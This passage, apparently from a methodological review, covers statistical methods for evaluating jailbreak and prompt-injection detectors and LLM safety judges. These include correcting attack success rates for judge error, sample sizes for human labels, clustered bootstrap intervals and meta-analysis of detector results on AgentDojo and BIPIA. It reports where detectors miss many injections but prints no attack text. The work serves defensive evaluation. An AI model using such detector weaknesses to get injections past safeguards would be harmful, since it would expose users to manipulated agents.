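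*A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only the responses that the StrongReject judge had flagged, so the labels can give StrongReject's precision but not its TPR. Labelling a random sample of 300 unflagged responses as well would have taken little work. If none of them were harmful, we could be fairly confident that less than 1% of all unflagged responses were harmful (the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). But if StrongReject had cleared 100,000 responses, 1% would be 1,000 missed harmful ones. Since the annotators confirmed 1,437 harmful responses, its TPR could then be as low as 59%.

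### How many labels are enough

For a simple random sample of attacks, the number needed to estimate a TPR of *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

For a TPR near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 138 attacks. At a base rate of 10%, annotators would have to read about 1,380 randomly drawn items to find that many. Drawing more items from the high score bands finds attacks faster, but the unequal weights usually make the estimate somewhat less precise, so 138 is best treated as a minimum.

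Low false-positive rates need far more labels. Estimating an FPR of 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500 benign items.

The usual approximation for AUC comes from Hanley and McNeil. With $n_1$ attacks, $n_0$ benign items and an AUC of *A*, the variance is about

$$\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}.$$

With 50 attacks and 50 benign items, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.039, so the true value could plausibly be about 0.08 higher or lower. Halving that margin takes 200 of each. A hundred labels per dataset are therefore enough to reveal a detector that has learned only its judge's labelling patterns, but too few to rank two good detectors.

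### Correcting an attack success rate

When a judge has labelled every response, a human-labelled subset can correct the total. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected ASR contains the true rate, so we can solve it for that rate. With sensitivity for the judge's TPR and specificity for one minus its FPR, this gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{reported} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

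Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for routine use.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, a simpler correction for judges that flag too much. In that study, HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974, and the published figures imply a specificity of about 0.84. The table applies both corrections to the study's responses and to an imaginary dataset where the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity but only 5% of responses are harmful.

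| | The study's responses | Dataset with few successes |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 45% | 5% |
| Reported by the judge | 53% | 20% |
| Reported rate × 0.835 | 44% | 17% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 45% | 5% |

Multiplying the flagged share by the precision works on the first dataset because the precision was measured there. The product is the share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged, which is below the true rate only because the judge missed a few harmful responses. Of 1,000 responses in the second dataset, the judge flags 49 of the 50 harmful ones and about 152 of the 950 harmless ones, so its precision drops from 0.835 to 0.24. Precision changes with the base rate even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

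The Rogan-Gladen estimate is only as good as the error rates that go into it. Lee and colleagues give an interval that carries the uncertainty of the human labels as well as that of the test set. Write θ for the true rate, *p* for the reported rate on *n* test items, $q_1$ for the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ harmful items, and $q_0$ for the specificity measured on $m_0$ harmless ones. The variance of the estimate is then about

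$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited responses and all 596 human labels from the jailbreak study, the 95% interval for the dataset with a true rate of 5% runs from 0% to about 9%. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because most errors are false successes when the true rate is low. The allocation rule from Lee and colleagues would therefore put roughly ten harmless items in the labelled set for every harmful one.

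Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is close to zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. With the same judge and a reported rate of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 0.2 wide for 200 labels. Their intervals for six chatbots on real preference data were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

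The correction is unreliable with very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the judge's estimated FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero.

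That study also builds an interval for items that come in groups. It resamples whole papers, because comments on the same paper resemble each other, and redraws the sensitivity and specificity each time. Attack datasets need the same method, with templates or harmful goals as the groups.

The correction magnifies errors in the reported rate more when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor is about 0.81 for HarmBench's classifier but 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B on the same responses. A one-point error in the reported rate therefore becomes 1.2 points after correction with HarmBench's classifier and about six with Qwen2.5-7B.

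*Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) uses the correction to test whether an ASR is below a limit, such as 5%. The method estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from a small human-labelled set, then calculates how low the judge's reported ASR must be to support a claim that the true ASR is below the limit. The reported ASR must be lower when the judge's error rates are less certain. The test limits the chance of a false claim of safety even with a finite number of labels.

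### One subset for each dataset

The Rogan-Gladen correction lets a researcher reuse one labelled set on datasets with different base rates, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the judge and its instructions don't change. But sensitivity and specificity can still differ between datasets, because some datasets contain more responses that are hard to judge.

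*AI Security Leaderboard* reports error rates by type of harm. Its automatic evaluator missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks overall, but 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time in both fields and the evaluator's FPR is 3% in both. Correcting both scores with the overall sensitivity would give about 26% for biology and 35% for cybersecurity, a difference due entirely to the evaluator's different miss rates.

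The real miss rates could be higher. The researchers drew two thirds of their sample to balance attempts the evaluator had labelled jailbroken against those it had labelled not jailbroken. If most attempts in the full pool were labelled not jailbroken, the missed jailbreaks need a larger weight than an unweighted rate gives them.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's answers it assesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two smaller models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, close to the 0 expected from guessing. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from one of them made the better model appear worse, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In simulations with a weak judge, a shared correction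 could give worse results than no correction.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing labels. This check needs labels for every model, so it requires most of the labelling that sharing would avoid.

Correcting each condition separately avoids the bias but can leave the difference between conditions too uncertain to support a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates under two experimental conditions separately, drawing the sensitivity and specificity 200,000 times from the range of values the labels allowed. This method also accounts for uncertainty when a judge missed nothing in a small sample, where a simple calculation would treat its sensitivity as exactly 1. The interval for the corrected difference included zero, and the paper drew no conclusion from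 it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the subset to estimate the judge's net error directly. It takes the judge's rate on the whole dataset and adds the average difference between labels in the subset (human minus judge). Suppose a judge labels 20% of 10,000 responses as harmful. In a random sample of 300, people label 5% as harmful and the judge labels 21%. The corrected estimate is 20% + (5% − 21%) = 4%.

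A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts. In the form that Fiedler gives, the estimate is

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{subset}}),$$

where $\bar{Y}_{\text{human}}$ is the human rate in the subset and the two $\hat p$ are the judge's rates on the whole dataset and on the subset. With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method picks the λ that gives the smallest variance.

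The next table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for 300 randomly drawn human labels and unlimited verdicts from a judge with the same error rates as HarmBench's classifier.

| Method | True rate 45% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.7 | 1.1 |

At a true rate of 45%, using the judge's verdicts makes the estimate more precise under every method. At 5%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is about twice as uncertain as one from the 300 human labels alone, and even PPI++ improves on those labels only slightly. For a model that resists most attacks, a researcher may get a better estimate by labelling more responses by hand than by correcting a judge.

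Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for Rogan-Gladen, which they find most useful when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

They still prefer Rogan-Gladen because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled items have a different base rate from the test items. This is a good argument when the labels come from an older dataset. If annotators draw a fresh random sample from each dataset, the base rates differ only by chance, and PPI++ seems the better choice. Items drawn by score band need their weights in this calculation too.

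Both methods correct a rate, such as an ASR. A detector's TPR or AUC is harder to correct with a judge's overall error rates, because the judge may err more often on items that the detector also gets wrong. Scoring the detector on the human labels alone is safest. To use the judge's verdicts as well, a researcher can estimate the number of attacks separately among flagged and unflagged items and calculate the TPR from the two estimates.

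### An audit of 150 models

Chang and colleagues studied whether two language models trained on the same data would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They took small models from 75 pretraining runs, three random seeds for each of 25 training datasets, and gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, producing 150 models. They measured vulnerability as the share of responses to jailbreak prompts that WildGuard did not classify as refusals.

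In one check, people labelled responses to 100 randomly drawn jailbreak prompts, with three responses per prompt from each of four similar models. The models came from an earlier round of the same safety training. Mean vulnerability was 0.477 according to WildGuard and 0.301 according to the human labels. WildGuard counted 212 refusals as compliance, more than a quarter of all refusals, and counted compliance as refusal only 10 times. A difference in definitions doesn't seem to explain the miscounted refusals, because WildGuard's definition of a refusal includes answers that redirect the user.

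A separate audit used 400 responses from across all 150 models, weighted by the size of the group each came from. The result was similar: WildGuard classified 54.9% of responses as vulnerable, and people classified 29.7% as vulnerable. Chang and colleagues then multiplied WildGuard's rates by its precision, with a separate factor for each prompt source. This lowered mean vulnerability across all models from 0.528 to 0.278, with an interval of 0.230 to 0.324. Multiplying by precision is adequate here because they measured it on the same models and prompt sources, and WildGuard missed only about 2% of the compliant responses.

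The factors from their first audit would have been less suitable. For HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's precision was 0.602 in the first audit, measured on twelve models from the earlier round of training, and 0.484 in the audit of the 150. A reported rate of 50% would become 30% with the first factor and 24% with the second. Chance may account for part of the gap, since the second factor has an interval of 0.363 to 0.601.

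The study's main finding also held with human labels, even though the judge, WildGuard, overstated vulnerability by more than half. Models from the same pretraining run were more alike in which prompts broke them than models from different runs. On the 1,200 responses from the four models, the same-run correlation exceeded the different-run correlation by 0.203 with WildGuard's labels and by 0.156 with human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294). The sample is too small to rule out that the judge inflated this difference considerably.

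### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human labels as true. Chang and colleagues had good reason to doubt this for the same 1,200 responses, because their two annotators disagreed in a consistent direction. In 152 cases, one annotator labelled a response a refusal and the other labelled it harmless compliance. The same annotator, who had also registered the study's predictions, chose refusal in 145 of these cases. The adjudicated label matched that annotator in 214 of all 332 disagreements and the other in 102, so different annotators could well have produced a human rate above 0.301.

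Even small human error rates matter when attacks are rare. With the 5% error rates from the earlier example of label noise, a true base rate of 1% would be measured as about 6%. Second opinions and adjudication help more with slips than with errors that both annotators make.

Latent-class models are meant to work without a perfect reference. They treat the true label as unknown and estimate the base rate and error rates that would best explain the pattern of agreement among several raters. This is impossible with two raters and one dataset, because the four possible combinations of labels for each item give only three independent proportions, and there are five unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three raters give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but leaves no data to check the model.

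In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two raters are enough to estimate error rates if they label two populations with different base rates. Their labels give six proportions, which can be used to solve for six unknowns (two error rates per rater and one base rate per population), but only if each rater is equally accurate in both populations. The error rates for biology and cybersecurity in *AI Security Leaderboard* show how easily this assumption can fail.

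These models usually also assume that the raters' errors are independent once we know the true label. Suppose two annotators and a judge all miss the same fifth of the attacks because those attacks are written in a code that none of them can read. They agree on every item, so the model estimates an error rate of zero for all three and a base rate that is a fifth too low. Using the tested detector as a rater carries a similar risk. If it shares errors with a judge, the model may count their agreement as evidence that both are right, which makes the labels circular again.

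More complex models allow items to differ in difficulty. Gröger and colleagues combined 496,377 yes-or-no answers from 933 crowd workers using a model that estimates each worker's skill and each image's quality. Medical experts then checked a subsample. Attack datasets rarely have that many annotators. With two or three, it is more realistic to treat the adjudicated labels as the reference, publish each annotator's labels separately, and recalculate the detector's score with each set.

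## How should results from several datasets be compared and combined?

Even with correct labels, a score is an estimate, because another few hundred attacks from the same source would give a slightly different score. Comparing datasets therefore requires knowing how precise each score is. This precision is harder to judge than usual for attack datasets, because many of their items are near-copies of each other.

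### Intervals within one dataset

DeLong's method gives an AUC a standard error without assuming anything about the shape of the score distributions. For each attack, it takes the share of benign items that score lower, with ties counting half. For each benign item, it takes the share of attacks that score higher. If $S_1^2$ and $S_0^2$ are the variances of these two lists of shares, and there are *P* attacks and *N* benign items, then

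$$\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{AUC}) = \sqrt{\frac{S_1^2}{P} + \frac{S_0^2}{N}}.$$

In the first AUC example, the three attacks outscored 100%, 100% and 50% of the benign items, and the three benign items were outscored by 67%, 83% and 100% of the attacks. Both lists average 0.83, which is the AUC. Their variances are 0.083 and 0.028, so the standard error is 0.19. The 95% interval runs from 0.46 to beyond 1, so we can learn almost nothing about the detector's AUC from these six items.

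To compute a bootstrap interval, a program draws items from the dataset with replacement until it has a new dataset of the same size, recalculates the score, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This works for any score, including the TPR at 1% FPR, as long as the program also recalculates the threshold in every resample.

Uncertainty in the threshold can greatly widen the interval around a TPR. For Llama 3.1 8B's TPR of 55.3% on AgentDojo, the ordinary formula for a percentage gives an interval of 51% to 60%, while Liu's bootstrap interval is 27% to 75%. The ordinary formula treats the threshold as fixed, but the threshold is uncertain because only about six of the 585 benign outputs lie above it.

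### Two detectors on the same items

When two detectors score the same items, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. The same attacks tend to be easy or hard for both detectors, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference between their results.

Suppose detector A catches 300 of 432 injections and B catches 318, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. If the detectors had scored different injections, the 95% interval for the difference would be −1.8 to 10.2 points. Suppose instead that they scored the same injections, and that A alone caught 30 and B alone caught 48. The other 354 don't affect the difference, and the interval narrows to 0.2 to 8.2 points.

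DeLong's method has a paired version for comparing two detectors' AUCs, which accounts for the correlation between their scores. *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, offers a bootstrap version of the paired comparison. It draws a set of items, calculates both detectors' AUCs on that set, and records the difference, repeating this 2,000 times by default.

These tests treat the detectors as fixed. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that DeLong's method assumes both fixed models and an independent random sample of test items. Cross-validation breaks this assumption because each fold's model trains on items that other folds use for testing. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, compared models that were equally good by construction. With ten-fold cross-validation, DeLong's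 test wrongly found a difference in 21% of the comparisons, instead of the intended 5%. Repeating the whole procedure 30 times raised this to 77%.

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out classifiers probably have this problem, since any two of them share most of their training data, but a released detector such as Prompt Guard 2 doesn't.

Resampling the test items doesn't measure the variation that comes from retraining a detector. *PIDS-Bench* trained a DeBERTa detector five times with different random seeds and found a mean FPR of 31.4% on difficult benign prompts. The lower end of the bootstrap interval was 2.6 points below the mean, but the standard deviation between seeds was 5.3 points. The bootstrap interval is fine for those five models together, but it would be too narrow for a claim about the next model trained the same way.

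### Near-copies

All the intervals so far assume independent items. Items in an attack dataset made by inserting three templates into hundreds of documents are not independent, because a detector that detects one item with a given template will probably detect the others.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for similarity among items from the same template or source prompt by drawing whole templates or prompts with replacement and including every item that belongs to each one. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this on simulated blood tests with six samples from each of 100 pigs. When samples from the same pig resembled each other, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval contained the true AUC in only 55% to 82% of simulations. The cluster bootstrap interval contained it in about 94%, but was up to 2.5 times as wide. Both methods worked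 when samples from the same pig hardly resembled each other.

A rough calculation shows how much precision can disappear. If each group has *m* items and the results for two items in a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Liu's first AgentDojo set has 144 injected outputs for each of three templates. Even a correlation of 0.1 between outputs that share a template would multiply the variance of the estimated TPR by 15, so the 432 injections would give about as much information as 28 independent ones. The 95% margin around a TPR of 69% would grow from 4 percentage points to 17.

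Liu resampled individual outputs, which only shows how the detector would do on more outputs with the same three templates. Resampling the templates wouldn't help much, because three templates give only ten different resamples, and one draw in nine contains a single template three times. With so few templates, it is better to show the TPR for each one.

Groups can also overlap. In BIPIA, one attack string appears in many documents, and Liu put four strings into each document. The clean version of each document is also a benign item. One way to handle this overlap is to resample strings and documents separately. If a resample contains a string twice and a document three times, the item that combines them counts six times.

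The same applies to benign items. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* measures how often five detectors reject paraphrases of 150 benign prompts. The FPR is based on 150 prompts, however many paraphrases there are.

### A random-effects analysis of four datasets

Liu's results for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 are a good test case for standard meta-analysis methods, which medical researchers use to combine studies. The analysis uses log-odds, ln(TPR/(1 − TPR)), so that intervals for the TPR stay between 0% and 100%. For *n* injections, the sampling variance of the log-odds is about 1/(*n* × TPR × (1 − TPR)).

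| Dataset | Injections | TPR at 1% FPR | Log-odds | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 3 templates | 432 | 69.4% | 0.82 | 0.0109 |
| AgentDojo, 5 other templates | 720 | 78.8% | 1.31 | 0.0083 |
| τ-bench | 584 | 57.9% | 0.32 | 0.0070 |
| BIPIA | 2,435 | 10.4% | −2.15 | 0.0044 |

Let $y_d$ be the log-odds for dataset *d* and $w_d$ one divided by its variance. The mean weighted by $w_d$ is −0.36, or a TPR of 41%. Cochran's *Q* adds up the squared distances from this mean,

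$$Q = \sum_d w_d\,(y_d - \bar y)^2.$$

If the true TPR were the same everywhere, *Q* would be about 3, the number of datasets minus one. It is 1,260, so sampling error can't explain the differences. Even if clusters of near-copies made every variance 15 times as large, *Q* would be 84, still far above 3.

I² is the share of the observed variation that sampling error doesn't explain:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q} = \frac{1260 - 3}{1260} \approx 99.8\%,$$

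where *k* is the number of datasets. Readers often take a high I² to mean that results differ a lot, but it only means that the differences are real. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* points out that effects with an I² of 90% could still all be large and beneficial. A detector with TPRs of 94%, 95%, 96% and 97% on four datasets of 10,000 attacks each would have an I² of 97%, and few operators would care about the variation.

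The size of the variation is τ, the standard deviation of the true log-odds between datasets (no relation to τ-bench). The most common estimator, from DerSimonian and Laird, is

$$\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_d - \sum w_d^2 / \sum w_d}.$$

For Prompt Guard 2 this gives τ = 1.73. For the imaginary detector it gives 0.30.

A random-effects mean weights each dataset by one divided by the sum of the between-dataset variance, τ², and the dataset's own variance. Because τ² is about 3 and none of the datasets' own variances exceeds 0.011, every dataset gets almost exactly a quarter of the weight, although BIPIA supplies 58% of the injections. The mean log-odds is 0.07, which corresponds to a TPR of 52%, compared with a pooled TPR of 35%.

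The 95% interval for this mean is 16% to 85%. The Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which allows for the small number of datasets, widens it to between 9% and 93%. *VISER* (2026) used the same estimator and a version of this adjustment to average a fake-iris detector's results over seven types of attack.

An interval for the mean doesn't describe how much datasets differ. For that we need a prediction interval, which estimates where the true TPR on a new dataset would fall. If μ is the mean log-odds and SE its standard error, the interval is

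$$\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}.$$

With four datasets, *t* is 4.3, and the interval runs from 0.03% to 99.98%. Some researchers use *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives 0.2% to 99.8%. So these four results are no use for predicting performance on a fifth dataset. The imaginary detector's interval, from 84% to 99%, would be informative despite an I² of 97%.

The interval is wide only partly because there are few datasets. Even if we knew the mean and τ exactly and they had these values, the interval would still be 3% to 97%. More datasets would help an operator only if they also helped to explain why the TPR varies.

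The analysis also treats AgentDojo's two sets as independent, although they share a source. Merging them lowers the mean to 44%. Leaving out BIPIA instead raises the mean to 69% and lowers τ to 0.52, but I² falls only to 97%. Because the mean changes this much when one dataset is added or removed, it reflects the choice of datasets more than the performance of Prompt Guard 2.

### TPR and FPR together

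Liu reports every TPR at an FPR of 1%, so we could analyse the TPRs on their own. When a detector keeps one threshold, as in Biswas's tests, the TPR and FPR both vary between datasets and tend to rise and fall together. If a dataset's items all score higher than usual, more attacks and more benign items cross the threshold.

Taking the plain means of TPR and FPR across datasets can give a pair of rates that the detector would not produce. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1% on one dataset, and 99% and 50% on another. The plain means are 74.5% and 25.5%. But the odds ratio between TPR and FPR is 99 on both datasets, and a detector with that odds ratio would catch 97% of attacks at an FPR of 25.5%. Averaging the log-odds of each rate and converting back gives a TPR of 90.9% and an FPR of 9.1%, which keeps the odds ratio at 99.

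Medical researchers use a bivariate model for this, which Reitsma and colleagues adapted to diagnostic tests in 2005. It has two levels:

1. Within each dataset, the numbers of flagged attacks and flagged benign items follow binomial distributions with that dataset's true TPR and FPR.
2. Across datasets, the log-odds of TPR and FPR follow a joint normal distribution.

The model's five parameters are two means, two variances and a covariance (*Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*). Medical papers use specificity instead of FPR, so the covariance changes sign. A strong positive correlation between TPR and FPR suggests that a shift in scores explains much of the variation, and an operator could correct for that by setting a threshold for each dataset. If TPR varies while FPR stays the same, new thresholds would help less.

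According to *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, Cochrane recommends models of this kind for medical reviews. For attack detectors, the main obstacle is a lack of data. Four datasets supply only eight rates for estimating five parameters, which is hardly enough to estimate a correlation. An attack-only dataset such as HarmBench can help estimate the mean TPR but not how TPR and FPR vary together. The model also relies on the labels being correct, so circular labels distort its summary as well as the scores that go into it.

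### Label method as a predictor

If the labels explain some of the variation, we can add them to the model. For an item labelled as an attack in dataset *d*, the log-odds that detector *j* flags it could be

$$\alpha_j + \beta\,C_{jd} + \gamma\,T_d + u_d + v_{jd}.$$

In this formula, $\alpha_j$ is the detector's general ability. $C_{jd}$ is 1 if the dataset's labels are circular for that detector and 0 otherwise, and $T_d$ is 1 for jailbreaks and 0 for injections. The random effect $u_d$ lets some datasets be harder for every detector, and $v_{jd}$ lets a dataset suit a particular detector. A model that combines fixed and random terms is called a mixed-effects model.

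*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) used a model of this type to compare medical prediction methods. The model included a random effect for each dataset and used dataset features, such as size, as predictors. A model for attack detectors also needs the $v_{jd}$ term, because PIGuard's success on BIPIA has little to do with how easy BIPIA is for other detectors. *ARB* (2026) found similar interactions in detectors of AI-written text. One detector held up better on short stories than on news, and the paper concluded that pooled averages would hide this.

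The model can't separate two features that always occur together. Suppose there are eight datasets:

| | Circular labels | Independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 4 datasets, TPR 90% | none |
| Injections | none | 4 datasets, TPR 60% |

The gap of 30 points could come entirely from the labels or entirely from the type of attack. Circular labels could also add 45 points while jailbreaks are really 15 points harder to detect. All of these explanations fit the data equally well, and adding more items or more datasets of the same two kinds would not change that. A Bayesian model will still return an estimate for each effect, but the researcher's prior assumptions determine how it divides the gap.

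Adding a second detector for which the jailbreak labels are independent does not settle whether circular labels inflated the first detector's jailbreak score. Suppose the first detector leads the second by 20 points on jailbreaks and by 5 on injections. The extra 15 points may come from circular labels, or the first detector may be better at jailbreaks.

Adding a jailbreak dataset with independent labels would in principle separate the effect of circular labels from the effect of attack type, but a single dataset is weak evidence when datasets vary so much. If τ is 1.73, as for Prompt Guard 2, the difference between one such dataset and three with circular labels has a standard error of about 2.0 on the log-odds scale. Even if circular labels raised the TPR from 50% to 90%, the log-odds would change by 2.2, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

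Relabelling the same items is much more efficient. Suppose annotators relabel a random sample from the four jailbreak datasets, and the detector's TPR on the sample is 90% by the old labels and 78% by the new ones. The labels then account for 12 of the 30 points. Both calculations use the same attacks, detector and datasets, so the variation between datasets largely cancels out. The other 18 points can't be attributed to the type of attack alone, because jailbreak and injection datasets also differ in length, format and wording.

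The wording of an attack depends heavily on the dataset it comes from. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection templates, sorted templates into clusters of similar text. Two templates that used the same set of techniques fell into the same cluster 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different benchmarks. The rate for random pairs was 15%. So comparing results from two benchmarks that use the same techniques also means comparing two styles of writing.

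PIDS-Bench could separate the effect of a benign prompt's source from that of its structure, because every collection had prompts with and without an instruction-like structure, such as "act as a…". Its DeBERTa detector raised more false alarms on some collections than on others, possibly because some contain more instruction-like prompts. The detector flagged 59% of the prompts with this structure and 25% of those without it. Within a single collection, the rates were 63% and 38%. Structure and source each had an effect after allowing for the other, and structure had the larger one (partial correlations of 0.25 and 0.17).

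Even with overlapping features, a handful of datasets can support only one or two predictors. The Cochrane Handbook recommends at least ten studies per predictor, according to *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviewed 100 medical meta-analyses and found that 61 looked for causes of variation, with a median of only six studies per subgroup. Those that reported a significant result had tried more predictors, as one would expect if some of the results were flukes. By the Cochrane rule, Fomin's 18 source datasets would be enough for one predictor, and Liu's four would not be enough for any.

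### Ranking detectors over many datasets

Another approach, which Janez Demšar recommended in an influential 2006 paper, is to rank the classifiers within each dataset and compare their average ranks. This avoids averaging TPRs that mean different things on different datasets. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if the rankings within each dataset were random.

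For the six detectors from Liu's study whose results appear in the earlier table, the ranks are:

| Detector | AgentDojo, 3 templates | AgentDojo, 5 others | τ-bench | BIPIA | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Wolf Defender | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.25 |
| Sheltron | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Prismor | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4.25 |
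| PIGuard | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4.50 |

The Friedman statistic is 6.7 with five degrees of freedom, for a *p*-value of about 0.24. The Nemenyi test, which Demšar suggests for comparing pairs of classifiers, requires two average ranks to differ by 3.8, and the largest difference here is 3.0. Neither test shows a significant difference, although many of the detectors differ by tens of percentage points on every dataset.

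A test on one dataset can find a significant difference between detectors even when the Friedman test across datasets does not, because the two tests use different samples. In a test on one dataset, the sample is the items, so thousands of injections can establish a small difference on BIPIA. The Friedman test uses the datasets as its sample, and there are only four, or effectively three because of the shared source. When all fifteen detectors are compared, the average ranks of two detectors would have to differ by more than ten places for the difference to be significant.

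For two detectors, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats the difference between their scores on each dataset as one observation. With five datasets, the test's two-sided *p*-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, even if one detector scores higher on all five, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six datasets.

Comparing every pair of detectors within a dataset requires many tests, and some may show a significant difference by chance. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs, so if all fifteen were equally good, about five pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. Two common corrections are Holm's method, which limits the chance of making even one false claim, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false claims among all claims.

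With four *p*-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Only the first result is significant under this method. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the *p*-values with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so all four results are significant.

Holm's method suits a few planned comparisons. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used it with DeLong's test to compare an original mammography classifier with three trained on extra data. The original had the highest AUC, at 0.737. Benjamini-Hochberg suits wider searches. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a safety evaluation of chatbots, applied it to its main tests and labelled the rest exploratory. The correction does little unless researchers choose the main tests before seeing the results.

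### Guidance from NIST and the AI Security Institute

Government institutes have started to recommend explicit statistical models for AI tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the US standards agency NIST. According to the agency's summary, *New Report*, it distinguishes two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a comparison of generalized accuracy also has to allow for the choice of questions.

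The report recommends mixed-effects models as one way to estimate generalized accuracy, and tests them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. They often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they require stronger assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. A detector normally gives the same text the same score each time, so variation across attempts matters mainly for attack success rates, where an attack may work on one try and fail on the next.

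The UK's AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a framework for data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions that are grouped by subject area. The institute argues that conventional methods ignore these levels and so overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

This guidance is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem of datasets that differ in kind. NIST's generalized accuracy is accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark. For a detector tested on BIPIA, those would be more BIPIA emails, and Liu's results show that performance on them predicts little about performance on AgentDojo. A statistical model with a level for datasets can describe the variation between them, but only if there are enough datasets to estimate that variation.

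### When a combined estimate is defensible

A random-effects mean is the average over a population of datasets, and the ones at hand are supposed to be a random sample from it. Researchers built AgentDojo and BIPIA for particular purposes, and other researchers adopted them because they were available, so they are not a random sample. This makes it hard to say which population Prompt Guard 2's mean TPR of 52% describes. The detector's TPR also differed from that mean by more than five points on each of the four datasets.

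The objection matters little when the results are close together, as with the imaginary detector, because any reasonable weighting gives about the same answer. A mixed-effects model can then also improve the estimate for a small dataset by pulling it towards the others, but this has almost no effect when the datasets differ widely. For a dataset with 20 attacks and a TPR near 50%, the dataset's own result would get about 30% of the weight in its estimate if τ were 0.30, and about 94% if τ were 1.73.

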